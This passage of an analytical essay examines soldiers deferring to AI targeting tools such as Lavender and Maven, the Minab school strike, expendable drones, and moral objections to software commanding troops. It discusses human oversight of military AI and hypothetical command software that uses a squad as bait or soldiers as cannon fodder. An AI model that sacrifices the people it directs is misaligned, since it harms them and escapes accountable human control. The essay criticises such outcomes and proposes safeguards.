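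The difference is large over many encounters. The table compares three rules over 1,000 encounters, 500 of them with hostile people. Each missed hostile person counts as one unit of harm and each harmless person shot counts as ten.

| When to fire | Harmless people shot | Hostile people missed | Harm | Harm if the machine is only 70% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the soldier thinks the person is hostile | 100 | 100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
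| When the machine labels the person hostile | 25 | 25 | 275 | 1,650 |
| Only when both agree | 5 | 120 | 170 | 520 |

Requiring agreement does the least harm of the three rules, but the soldier lets 120 hostile people go instead of 25, and some of them may shoot at her squad. If a wrongful shot were less than 4.75 times as bad as a missed one, following the 95% machine alone would do less harm. If the machine were only 70% reliable, even agreement would give only 90% confidence that the person is hostile, so never firing (500 units) would do slightly less harm than any of the rules.

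Two of the assumptions make the machine's advice look better than it would be in practice. In most towns, far fewer than half the people a soldier meets are hostile. If only one in ten is, and the machine labels a man hostile while she thinks he is harmless, the chance that he is hostile is about 35%, not 83%. The soldier's and the machine's errors are also unlikely to be independent, since smoke or a long object in someone's hand can mislead both. And if she sees the label before she decides, her agreement may just repeat it. She would then shoot more harmless people than the table suggests.

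### Lavender

The best-known account of people approving a machine's targets almost automatically comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published *‘Lavender’* in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

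According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found the system about 90% accurate, and then approved wide use of its lists. After that, when Lavender marked someone, staff were in effect required to "treat that as an order" and did not have to examine the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human". Staff mainly checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in those roles.

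If the 90% applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. Spending 20 seconds on every name would take one person about 206 hours, or five working weeks, so a few officers could get through the list quickly. But if they looked only at the target's sex, a man wrongly marked as a militant would pass the check as easily as an actual militant. Spending an extra minute on the same check would have made little difference.

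All three sources of a machine's authority appear in this account. Officers deferred under pressure, the system had processed more data than they could read, and the army had told them they did not have to check. This permission seems to have mattered most, because officers who have no duty to look at the evidence will seldom find a reason to resist the other two influences and refuse.

The Israeli military disputes much of this. It says it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and says analysts must examine each target independently. The claims about the 20-second reviews, the error rate and the instruction to accept Lavender's output come from anonymous officers, and no public investigation has tested them. The officers' accounts are credible because they are detailed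 and agree with one another, but they don't show how common 20-second reviews were across the army.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a user selects a target that the AI has detected, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack. Its large-scale use began with the American and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

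One of the places hit that day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts differ. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign as head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*.

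Reports largely agree that the school was a target because its building once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and US databases still listed it as military. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015. According to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military database. The data error therefore seems to have been a human one, made years before the war.

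AI's part in the strike is less certain. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others who said in March that the compound would have been on a target list that people had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. In September, Bloomberg's sources in the Pentagon's internal inquiry named over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. Some CENTCOM personnel had reportedly expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent information about a site, but it did not do so for Minab. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

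Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not select targets independently. Both could be true if the software raised the priority of a site already on the military's list. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so outsiders can't tell whether it did. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, believes a person made the final decision, and Cooper has said that people always do.

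| Claim about Minab | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| US databases wrongly listed the school as military | Consistent reports from several outlets, citing officials and satellite images |
| US forces used Maven to prepare strikes at great speed | Established |
| Staff relied on Maven to catch old intelligence | Alleged by officials familiar with an unpublished inquiry |
| Maven recommended the school | Reported; its exact role is unclear |
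| AI mistook the school for a base | No public evidence |
| A person approved the strike | Required by policy and believed by Petraeus; the Pentagon has not published how it happened |

If Bloomberg's sources are right, CENTCOM staff took the absence of a warning from the software as a sign that the target was sound, so the software could have influenced the result without anyone obeying a bad recommendation. This type of deference is harder to notice than the kind in Holbrook's experiments, because an analyst who receives no warning doesn't experience a disagreement. In the experiments, the robot openly disagreed and participants knew they were changing their answer.

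More AI might have saved the school. Albergotti points out that software could have compared old and new satellite images, and that even a scan of Iranian business listings found the school. People have made similar mistakes without Maven. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. Minab therefore does not show that targeting with AI is more dangerous per strike than targeting without it. The stronger worry is volume, since the same error rate kills more people if a force attacks more targets.

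Defense One (2026) concluded that Maven allows targeting to move faster than people can validate the steps. Staff cuts also made validation harder. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had cut the staff of its civilian harm units by about 90%, and that CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these units reviewed the Minab site. If the one person left at CENTCOM had checked all 1,000 targets during the first 24 hours, working without a break, they would have had about 86 seconds for each.

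The accuracy of Maven's image recognition has also been a concern. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and that Air Force Times recounted after the strike, put it at about 60%, against 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Analysts who deferred to software with those scores would usually be making a mistake. But the figures predate the war by two years and concern recognising objects in images. The problem in Minab was an outdated database record of a building's purpose, which someone had entered years earlier.

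Witnesses at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a congressional hearing held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September, warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. One witness, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, later told O'Connor that operators' time to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that a design flaw can cause outsized problems when software does so much of the work of combining intelligence. He did not say how many seconds or minutes operators have, and no public figure for Maven corresponds to Lavender's 20 seconds.

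### Keeping refusal possible

Airlines have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. In the podcast with Lushenko and colleagues, Sparrow credited the industry with training people to consider that their instruments may be wrong and with maintaining the skills they need to check them. Soldiers who never practise without a machine will not know how to verify its information, so telling them to do so is useless.

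Lushenko described an exercise at the Army War College that tried to teach this. One group of officers planned without AI, another used it to look for things they had missed, and a third had it draft a policy from the start. When the groups compared their work, the instructors concluded that officers need enough experience of their own to recognise when the AI's output is nonsense. Lushenko would therefore have officers learn to plan without AI before they use it, and repeat this at each stage from lieutenant to colonel. He reported no scores, so the exercise is better evidence of what instructors believe than of how much the method helps.

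A more demanding exercise would include some deliberately wrong recommendations, along with correct ones that seem wrong at first. Instructors could then count how often people accepted wrong recommendations and how often they rejected correct ones, so someone who refused everything would fail. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose something similar for military academies, where officers would practise contesting a machine's recommendations, record their reasons for each decision and keep non-digital methods in reserve.

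To protect the soldier's judgement from the machine's influence, the headset could have her record what she thinks of the man in the doorway before it shows its label. This is not enough alone, because Holbrook's participants also answered first and still changed their minds. But if the weapon's software required her first answer to match the label, a later change of mind could not produce the shot. This rule did the least harm in the table, but it would be slow and might be intolerable in a firefight.

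Displaying the machine's confidence is less promising, since it made no significant difference in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed. Specific facts that a person can act on may work better. For Minab, the useful fact would have been the date someone last confirmed what the building was for. Albergotti reports that reviewers with only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

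CENTCOM, the Pentagon and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, The Yeshiva World reports. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. It still can't correct the military's main databases. These changes could well prevent another Minab, but they give staff a better reason to assume that a target without a warning is safe to strike. The display should therefore distinguish sites the software has checked and found consistent from sites it could not check.

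Armies can also remove the penalty for refusing. They could require a short reason for approvals as well as refusals, or audit a random sample of both. Either measure requires records of what the machine recommended and what the person did. According to Tech Policy Press, when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024 that had killed civilians, it said it was not possible to determine whether it had used AI. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides.

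None of this works without time, but providing that time may be less of a burden than advocates of speed suggest. At the Iran campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, half an hour of human review per target would take 170 hours, or about 21 people on eight-hour shifts. CENTCOM's former civilian harm team of ten could have spent 14 minutes on each target, while its one remaining member would have had less than a minute and a half. Reviewers could also do much of this work before a war starts for fixed sites such as the Minab compound, but they would not have that extra time for mobile missile launchers.

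The soldier looking at the man in the doorway can't call a reviewer and may have only seconds to choose. Her best protection against a wrong label from the machine is to have practised ignoring such labels, and to know that her army will not treat holding fire as disobedience even if the man turns out to have been hostile.

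## Expendable machines and soldiers' lives

If the soldier's squad had a small robot, most people would want it to go through the doorway before her, because the army can replace a robot but not her. This preference is a large part of the case for teams of crewed and uncrewed systems, and Sparrow and Henschke extend it into an argument for letting machines give orders. But acting on the preference requires a robot that can do the job and a commander who is willing to lose it.

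### Expendable, attritable and recoverable

Armed forces sort uncrewed systems by how willing they are to lose them. The clearest American definitions come from a defence bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2023, which Milonas, Knight and Hundman describe in *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024), a report for the Pentagon. The bill divided uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed ones into three categories:

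- An expendable aircraft flies one mission, and its users plan to lose it. The bill capped its price at $3 million.
- An attritable aircraft flies several missions but "may not return". The cap was $10 million.
- An exquisite aircraft also flies several missions, but its loss is not acceptable. The cap was $25 million.

The Royal Air Force has similar tiers of drones. Drone Wars UK's *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2024) describes them as disposable drones, attritable drones that should survive but whose loss the force can accept, and drones whose loss would significantly affect how the force fights.

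A machine is "recoverable" if a unit can get it back and use it again, however much its loss would matter. The US Army calls its Launched Effects drones "attritable or optionally recoverable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The primer adds that operators can sometimes recover even a one-way attack drone, which carries a warhead and normally blows up with its target.

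The price caps never became law, and the Air Force opposed them. A 1999 Pentagon test report called the Predator drone attritable because it cost less than $3.5 million and would not expose sensitive technology if it came down in enemy territory. By 2020 the Air Force was suggesting a price range of $2 million to $20 million. Small Wars Journal's *Addressing and Amending “Attritability” of Unmanned Vehicular Systems* (2026) criticizes the term for still having no definition in law or formal policy, although Congress has repeatedly called it ambiguous.

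Prices of uncrewed aircraft differ by a factor of more than 3,000. LUCAS, an attack drone that the United States has used against Iran, costs $35,000, according to Small Wars Journal. The Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, costs $6 million to $8 million without some of its mission systems (Trevithick, *MQ-58 Valkyrie Drones Now Cost $6M-$8M Each*, 2026). The Air Force's budget request for CCAs would cover about 40 aircraft if each cost just under $25 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*. Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) values a US Navy drone that Iran shot down in 2019 at $130 million.

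| Machine | Price | Category |
|---|---|---|
| LUCAS | $35,000 | Expendable |
| Switchblade 600, a one-way weapon against armour | About $100,000 | Expendable |
| Launched Effects | About $501,000 | Attritable or recoverable |
| Valkyrie | $6 million to $8 million | Attritable |
| CCA | Perhaps just under $25 million | Unsettled |
| The Navy drone | $130 million | Exquisite |

The labels do not always match the machines. The Pentagon chose the Switchblade for a programme of "attritable" systems, although the weapon normally flies only once. A CCA costing $24 million would have counted as "exquisite" under the House's caps, but the Air Force wants such aircraft so it can take more risks with them. An officer therefore can't use the label to judge how much danger to accept to save a machine.

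The policy is clearer for small drones. In July 2025, the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* promised every squad "low-cost, expendable drones" by the end of 2026. According to an instruction quoted in FLYING's *Hegseth Orders Pentagon Drone Surge*, small drones "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes" and units should treat them as consumable.

### Three claims about losing machines

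Someone who calls a machine expendable may mean that losing it is not a moral loss, that it should take risks in place of people, or that it is cheap. Each claim can be true when the others are false, but official definitions tend to combine them. Milonas and colleagues, for example, use "attritable" for aircraft that are low in cost, "emphasize the value of life" and suit places too dangerous for crewed aircraft.

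Price does not determine whether something matters morally. The Navy's drone was expensive, but Iran did not wrong the drone by destroying it. A stray dog costs an army nothing, yet driving it into a minefield would be cruel. If engineers ever built a machine that could suffer, its suffering would matter even if the machine were cheap.

Sending a machine could also be right even if its loss mattered morally. Many people accept sending dogs ahead of soldiers to search for explosives, yet think a dog's death is a real loss. A machine that is cheap and has no moral value can still be the wrong choice. A $35,000 drone can't carry a wounded man down a staircase, and a drone with a poor camera may kill bystanders whom a soldier would have recognised.

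The claim that machines are cheap is the one most likely to hold in some circumstances and not in others. JAPCC's *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2026), from a NATO-linked centre for air power, recommends such aircraft as "affordable mass". But *CCA Sticker Shock* (Sharp, 2025) warns that the purchase price is only part of what a weapon costs. Small Wars Journal calculates that a force using 10,000 LUCAS drones a month would spend $350 million a month on making them, and that 200,000 a month would cost $7 billion. It also points out that a wreck may reveal secrets to the enemy and that a cheap machine may depend on scarce parts. A drone that is easy to replace in peacetime could be too scarce to lose on an island that supply ships can't reach.

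### Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk

The philosopher Bradley Strawser gave the best-known argument for using machines to protect soldiers in "Moral Predators", a 2010 article about remotely piloted aircraft. Under his "principle of unnecessary risk", anyone who orders another person to pursue a good goal must not, other things being equal, expose that person to a potentially lethal risk unless taking it helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The means must also not violate the demands of justice or make the world worse.

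The argument for uncrewed aircraft then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Commanders must not impose unnecessary lethal risks on people whom they order to pursue a good goal.
2. An uncrewed aircraft removes the risk to a pilot over the target.
3. On some missions, it can do the job as well and as justly as a crewed aircraft.
4. Therefore, commanders ought to use uncrewed aircraft on those missions.

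The Brooklyn Rail (2016) suggests that the obligation to remove soldiers from danger is less compelling if their objective is unjust. Strawser can accept this objection, because his principle covers only good goals. A commander with an unjust objective should call off the mission, which would protect the pilot at least as well as a drone would.

Other critics think it is unfair to kill people who have no chance to shoot back. Strawser replies that drones continue "a long historical trajectory of removing a warrior ever farther from his foe" (quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, 2014). Archers and gunners also killed from a distance. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks drones are a new kind of wrong, but it won't persuade someone who already objected to long-range artillery.

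A more serious worry is that armies will protect their soldiers at civilians' expense. A force might bomb a building from the air when soldiers could have searched it and spared the family in the basement. Strawser's principle does not permit this if the bombing violates the demands of justice. The dispute is then about whether the third premise holds, which will vary from case to case. A drone may give its operator a narrower view than a soldier has on the spot, but it can also watch a house for hours, or fly low for a closer look when a pilot would have to stay away.

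The phrase "other things being equal" allows a commander to consider the cost of removing a risk, but Strawser's principle includes no rule for weighing money against lives. If a drone costs slightly more than a crewed aircraft, the duty to use it seems clear. If it costs a hundred times more, spending the money on armour or ambulances might save more soldiers.

### From going first to giving orders

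The principle also applies beyond aircraft. It explains why a bomb-disposal team sends a robot to inspect a suspicious bag, and it supports Ukraine's use of ground robots on supply routes that Russian drones watch. The plans for CCAs follow similar reasoning. In *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (2026), The Aviationist expects them to take on high-risk missions that crewed fighters have traditionally flown, and the Congressional Research Service lists protecting human pilots among their purposes.

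Sparrow and Henschke, citing Strawser's article, apply the duty to avoid unnecessary risk to the question of whether humans or machines should give orders. They argue that machine direction can prevent fratricide, and that it gives the enemy fewer chances to fire because it identifies and ranks targets quickly. They add that a force with a just cause has strong moral reasons to be as powerful as possible.

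This extends the principle considerably. When a robot inspects a bag, nobody has to stand next to it, but when software sends a platoon across a field, the soldiers still have to cross. The software is only supposed to make the crossing safer, so whether the principle favours machine direction depends on how much safer it makes the soldiers and whether they could get the same benefit from advice.

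A platoon of 30 soldiers might have to cross open ground where each soldier has a 0.1% chance of dying per minute. Their officer's route takes ten minutes, for 0.3 expected deaths. Software finds a four-minute route, which reduces expected deaths to 0.12. The principle gives the officer a strong reason to use the software's route, but not yet a reason to let the software order the platoon across. If the soldiers are waiting behind a wall, she can check the route without putting them in danger.

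If the soldiers are already in the open, a two-minute check adds 0.06 expected deaths, so it is worth making only if catching bad routes prevents more deaths than that. Sparrow and Henschke's argument is therefore much stronger for an ambush or an incoming missile than for a plan a staff prepares the day before.

Sparrow told Scharre that he expects people to be very quick to adopt technologies that save their lives, such as software that assesses threats. He is probably right, but soldiers who welcome such software's warnings may not want it to decide which of them goes first.

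Strawser might not welcome the extension either. In UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*, he opposes drones that attack without a pilot because "You need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible." His objection may not cover software that sends soldiers across a field, since the software does not itself kill anyone. But it suggests that he would not accept lower risk as sufficient by itself.

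### When soldiers protect machines

Machines can go into danger ahead of soldiers only where they can do the work. If Sparrow and Henschke's forecast is right, people will keep doing much of the dangerous work while the software that directs them runs on a computer somewhere safer. Sparrow told Scharre that this could harm recruitment, since few people would sign up to be "fodder for the machines".

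In the 2023 article, Sparrow and Henschke consider the possibility that an AI general might use soldiers as cannon fodder to clear the way for a more powerful uncrewed system. They distinguish the fear that machines will risk lives needlessly from the objection that machines should not risk human lives at all. They argue that the fear is a doubt about how well military AI works, and that it should fade if minotaurs win battles and reduce the danger to soldiers. Casualty figures could not resolve the objection, because it concerns who may give such orders and whether the orders treat soldiers as mere means.

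Better overall results would not entirely remove that fear. A brigade might lose 100 soldiers in a month under human direction and 80 under software direction. If 15 of the 80 died guarding machines that a factory could have replaced within a week, the software would have saved lives overall, but those 15 soldiers would still have died needlessly. The army would notice this only if it recorded why soldiers were put at risk each time.

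Human commanders also treat soldiers as expendable. In field studies for RUSI, a British defence institute, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds described how Russia sent small groups of poorly trained infantry towards Ukrainian lines. Defenders who fired at them revealed their own positions, which Russian drones could locate and artillery could then attack. Armies usually send drones ahead to spare the infantry, but Russia used infantry to expose targets for its drones. This shows that a force can have plenty of drones and still send people first if its commanders place little value on their lives. It is not evidence about how machines would command, because people chose the tactic.

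### The price of an escort

The trade between soldiers and machines can also arise when a commander values both. Suppose a CCA worth $25 million has a 50% chance of being lost on its way home. A crewed fighter could escort it and remove that risk, but the escort would add a 2% risk that its pilot dies. (All the figures are invented.)

A planner might price a life at $13 million, roughly the figure the US Department of Transportation uses to judge whether safety measures are worth their cost. The escort saves $12.5 million on average (0.50 × $25 million) and costs $260,000 in expected loss of life (0.02 × $13 million), so the planner sends it. The planner would hold the escort back only if they priced a life above $625 million ($12.5 million ÷ 0.02).

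The same risks give very different results for other machines:

| Machine | Average saving from the escort | Price of a life at which the planner stops sending it |
|---|---|---|
| Launched Effects drone, $501,000 | $250,500 | $12.5 million |
| Valkyrie, $7 million | $3.5 million | $175 million |
| CCA, $25 million | $12.5 million | $625 million |
| The Navy drone, $130 million | $65 million | $3.25 billion |

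At $13 million a life, the planner would risk a pilot to protect every machine in the table except the Launched Effects drone. These calculations leave out the risk to the escort's own aircraft. A 2% chance of losing a $100 million fighter would add an average of $2 million to the cost, making it less attractive to escort the Valkyrie but not changing the decision.

Over 100 such flights, escorts for CCAs would save 50 aircraft and lose two pilots. Many people who would accept a 2% risk on one flight would hesitate to trade two pilots for 50 aircraft, although the policy is the same. Their hesitation does not prove the planner wrong, since armies also accept small risks to save money when they send drivers out on icy roads. But a price based on ordinary safety decisions may not suit an order that sends a particular person into enemy fire.

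Losing the aircraft could also lead to deaths later. If the force can't replace it in time, a pilot may have to fly its next mission. The escort causes 0.02 expected deaths and saves half an aircraft on average, so it saves lives overall if each lost aircraft would lead to more than 0.04 deaths, or one for every 25 aircraft. The planner would then have a reason to send the escort without putting a price on a life. This is the best justification for risking soldiers to protect a machine, and it is much stronger for a scarce machine than for an expensive one with spares in reserve.

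Under Strawser's principle, the commander would ask what the escort is for. Escorting the CCA serves the mission if it is carrying the only radar that can warn the rest of the formation, but mainly protects property if it has finished its work and is flying home. A safer means, such as a second uncrewed aircraft or a longer route, might also protect the CCA.

Software that plans missions will make such trades even if nobody explicitly sets a price on a life. If its designers tell it to preserve both aircraft and crews, the relative weights they choose will imply a price. An air force could estimate that price by gradually raising the price of the aircraft in a simulation until the software recommends an escort. Officers could then reject the implied price before the software is used on real missions.

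Officers have proposed such escorts in a war game. In Lin-Greenberg's study, one team that had lost a Predator drone, worth about $4 million, planned to protect later drone flights with fighter jets. The team also threatened retaliation, so it probably wanted to deter further attacks as well as save drones.

### Attachment to robots

People may also protect machines because they have grown fond of them. Julie Carpenter, who studies how people relate to robots, interviewed 23 members of US military bomb-disposal teams for her 2013 doctoral thesis. Some had named their robots, and some were angry or sad when an explosion destroyed one. But they described the robots as tools and said these feelings did not affect their work. Carpenter worried that attachment could still make operators hesitate to send a robot into danger. Her interviews are good evidence that the feelings exist, but they do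 not show that anyone has died because of them.

In experiments published in 2019, Sari Nijssen and colleagues had participants read about dilemmas in which they could sacrifice one individual to save a group of injured people. The individual was a human, a humanlike robot or an obviously mechanical robot. Participants were less willing to sacrifice a robot the more human its description made it seem, especially if the description attributed feelings to it, and some were prepared to leave the injured people in danger to spare it.

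These were imaginary dilemmas, and most military machines look nothing like people. A pilot is unlikely to become as attached to a CCA as a bomb-disposal technician does to a robot she has worked with for months. Machines that talk may pose a greater risk. Soldiers could feel more loyal to a battlefield assistant with a name and a friendly voice than to a jet, even if the army had backed up the assistant's software and would lose only the hardware. An army can reduce the problem by not giving machines names, faces or lines about how they feel.

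### Whether expendable forces make war easier to start

Machines that save soldiers' lives in each war could still lead to more deaths if they make wars more frequent. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that leaders may commit forces more readily when those forces seem disposable, and may become used to losses that once would have made them reconsider. Studies that Lin-Greenberg reviews support part of this argument. In them, US presidents, national security officials and the American public were all more willing to support using drones than crewed aircraft.

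Lin-Greenberg studied how people respond after an enemy shoots down a drone. He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four of the teams. For the other three, it was a crewed MC-12, and all four people on board had died.

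All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the teams that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance, or about 3%, that the three teams recommending strikes were the three that lost crews. The discussions also differed in tone. An officer on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off," while one of the drone teams agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator."

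The games compared the loss of a drone with the loss of a crewed aircraft in which four people died, so they could not separate the effect of having a crew from the effect of the deaths. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar incident, and in some versions the pilot was captured or rescued. Officers favoured a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived.

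Real incidents fit the pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia launched air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran destroyed the $130 million Navy drone in 2019, President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board. The United States responded with a cyberattack.

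Whether drones make war more or less likely overall depends on how often incidents occur and how likely each one is to escalate. If crewed aircraft are involved in ten incidents a year and each has a 10% chance of leading to serious fighting, there will be an average of one serious fight a year. If the chance with drones is only 2%, the average is lower as long as incidents are less than five times as common. No one has good estimates of the real numbers. Enemies may also shoot at drones more often because they expect little retaliation, as participants did in another of Lin-Greenberg's war games. MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes his later book, which calls such incidents "new rungs on the escalation ladder".

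There is therefore fairly good evidence that drones make it easier to start using force, but not that they lead to more large wars. A campaign of small strikes can still kill many civilians without escalating into a war between states.

This also affects Strawser's argument, because his principle rules out means that make the world worse. A supporter can reply that body armour and field surgery also reduce casualties, and nobody would deny them to soldiers. The comparison is fair for a particular mission, where withholding protection would punish soldiers for decisions politicians might make later. It is a weaker defence of building a whole force of expendable machines, because armour only reduces the number of soldiers who die, while such a force could let a government fight without risking any.

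The restraint Lin-Greenberg found may not extend to more valuable machines. The Predator was an old design, and one participant joked that Katunia was helping the United States retire it. Another officer said that for an extremely sensitive aircraft, the United States could send special forces or carry out a strike. The loss of a new CCA with secret software on board might prompt such a response. Soldiers might then die recovering the wreck, even though the Air Force bought the aircraft to keep pilots safe.

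Teams that include people are less likely to benefit from this restraint. An enemy that fires at a CCA next to an F-22 may hit the F-22, and killing its pilot would make retaliation more likely. A force in which software directs infantry would put even more people in danger. Its government would still have to explain soldiers' deaths, so machine direction alone would do little to make it politically easier to start a war.

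## Moral objections to command by machines

Many people would object to letting software command soldiers even if it kept more of them alive than human officers do. Philosophers call such an objection deontological, meaning that it would rule out an arrangement even if the arrangement had the best results. Sparrow and Henschke discuss three deontological objections to minotaurs. They see merit in these objections but reply that human commanders also send people to their deaths and that soldiers agree to this when they enlist. They conclude that anyone judging minotaurs overall has to resolve a clash between Kantian and consequentialist intuitions, roughly between what an army owes each soldier and what produces the best results.

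### Using soldiers merely as means

Immanuel Kant held that people must always treat one another as ends, never merely as means. A captain who posts a private to guard a bridge uses him as a means of holding the bridge. But she does not use him merely as a means if she also treats him as someone with a life and choices of his own, for example by telling him the truth about the danger and not risking his life for nothing.

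The objection to machine command can be set out like this:

1. Nobody may use soldiers merely as means.
2. A commander avoids doing so only by respecting soldiers as people who can choose for themselves.
3. A machine cannot respect anyone.
4. Therefore a machine in command would use soldiers merely as means, and no army may put one there.

The objection that command software treats soldiers as mere means faces a difficulty, because only an agent can use people. A hammer can't respect a carpenter, but it doesn't treat the carpenter as a means either. Sparrow (2016) faced the same difficulty over autonomous weapons in *Robots and respect*. If the weapon is just a tool, the officer who launches it does the killing, and whether the enemy is respected depends on that officer. Likewise, if command software is just a tool, the army is using the soldiers, and it can do so respectfully or not. If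 the software were a full moral agent, it could respect the soldiers itself.

The objection is strongest for software that falls between a tool and a moral agent. Suppose a general tells a program to hold a valley with as few losses as possible, and the program sends one squad forward to draw fire away from the rest. No person decided to use the squad as bait, and perhaps no person would have. Sparrow thinks an "artificial agent" might have enough agency to come between a human's intention and what is done, but not enough to be a moral agent. In that case, no one capable of respecting the soldiers would have considered the plan that used them as bait.

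Sparrow and Henschke reply that human commanders may also have to treat soldiers in ways they could not justify in terms of the soldiers' own interests. But this shows only that officers sometimes fail to respect their soldiers, and the objection is that a machine can never respect them. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins make the relevant point about killing in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, where they argue that the capacity to act for moral reasons is what matters, whether or not someone exercises it.

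I think a callous colonel's unused capacity should still comfort the squad in the valley, mainly for a practical reason. A sergeant can argue with the colonel or shame him, and the colonel may see that he was wrong. If software sends the squad forward, the sergeant has to find a person who can overrule it.

### Power that cannot give reasons

The republican objection comes from a tradition in political philosophy whose best-known modern defender, Philip Pettit, understands freedom as not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power. The standard example is a slave whose kind master leaves him alone. The slave is still unfree because the master could interfere whenever he liked.

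1. Anyone with arbitrary power over people dominates them, even without abusing it.
2. Power is arbitrary unless it has to track the interests of the people under it, through a process of giving and asking for reasons.
3. Machines cannot take part in that process.
4. Therefore a machine in command would dominate its soldiers.

A language model can explain a plan, answer an objection and change the plan in response, so the claim that machines cannot give reasons looks weaker now than it did in 2023. The model's explanation may have little to do with the calculation that produced the order, but human officers also make up reasons for their orders afterwards.

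A more basic problem is that laws can't give reasons either. The reasons for a speed limit come from the people who made it, yet republicans think people can be free under laws that come out of deliberation about their interests. A program that assigns guard duty is a lot like a law if the soldiers can read its rules and a committee can change them after complaints, but much less like one if nobody can explain its choices. According to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it when necessary, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible.

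In many armies a soldier may refuse a plainly unlawful order and can complain later about a bad one, so a superior's power has some limits. Sparrow and Henschke understate these limits when they reply to the republican objection by saying that soldiers are already, "arguably", subject to the arbitrary power of their superiors. The objection is therefore compatible with machine command only if soldiers under software can complain to someone who is able to get the software changed. The condition also applies to suppliers, because a company that could alter the software without the army's review would have arbitrary power over the soldiers, however well the software behaved.

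### What machine command expresses

Even after answering the other two objections, Sparrow and Henschke find it hard to avoid a sense that something is wrong with giving machines the authority to send people to their deaths. Their explanation amounts to a third argument:

1. People are valuable in a way that machines are not.
2. Placing people under a machine's command expresses the idea that machines are more important than people, or at least better.
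3. An army should not express that idea about its soldiers.
4. Therefore an army should not place soldiers under a machine's command.

Being better at a task is different from being more important. A lieutenant of 23 may command a sergeant of 40, and nobody infers that her life is worth more than his. Similarly, putting software in charge of routes might mean only that it chooses routes better, which could be true and need not insult anyone. The arrangement more plausibly implies that the software is more important than the soldiers if the army also sends soldiers to die guarding the computers.

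What an act expresses also depends partly on convention. Sparrow (2016) gives the example of mutilating a dead enemy, which causes no suffering but is a war crime because it shows profound disrespect. Ideas about what counts as mutilation can change, even though the duty to respect the dead is fundamental. Ideas about machine command could change too. For example, a recruit who has spent years taking directions from a delivery app may not feel insulted by taking them from an army's program.

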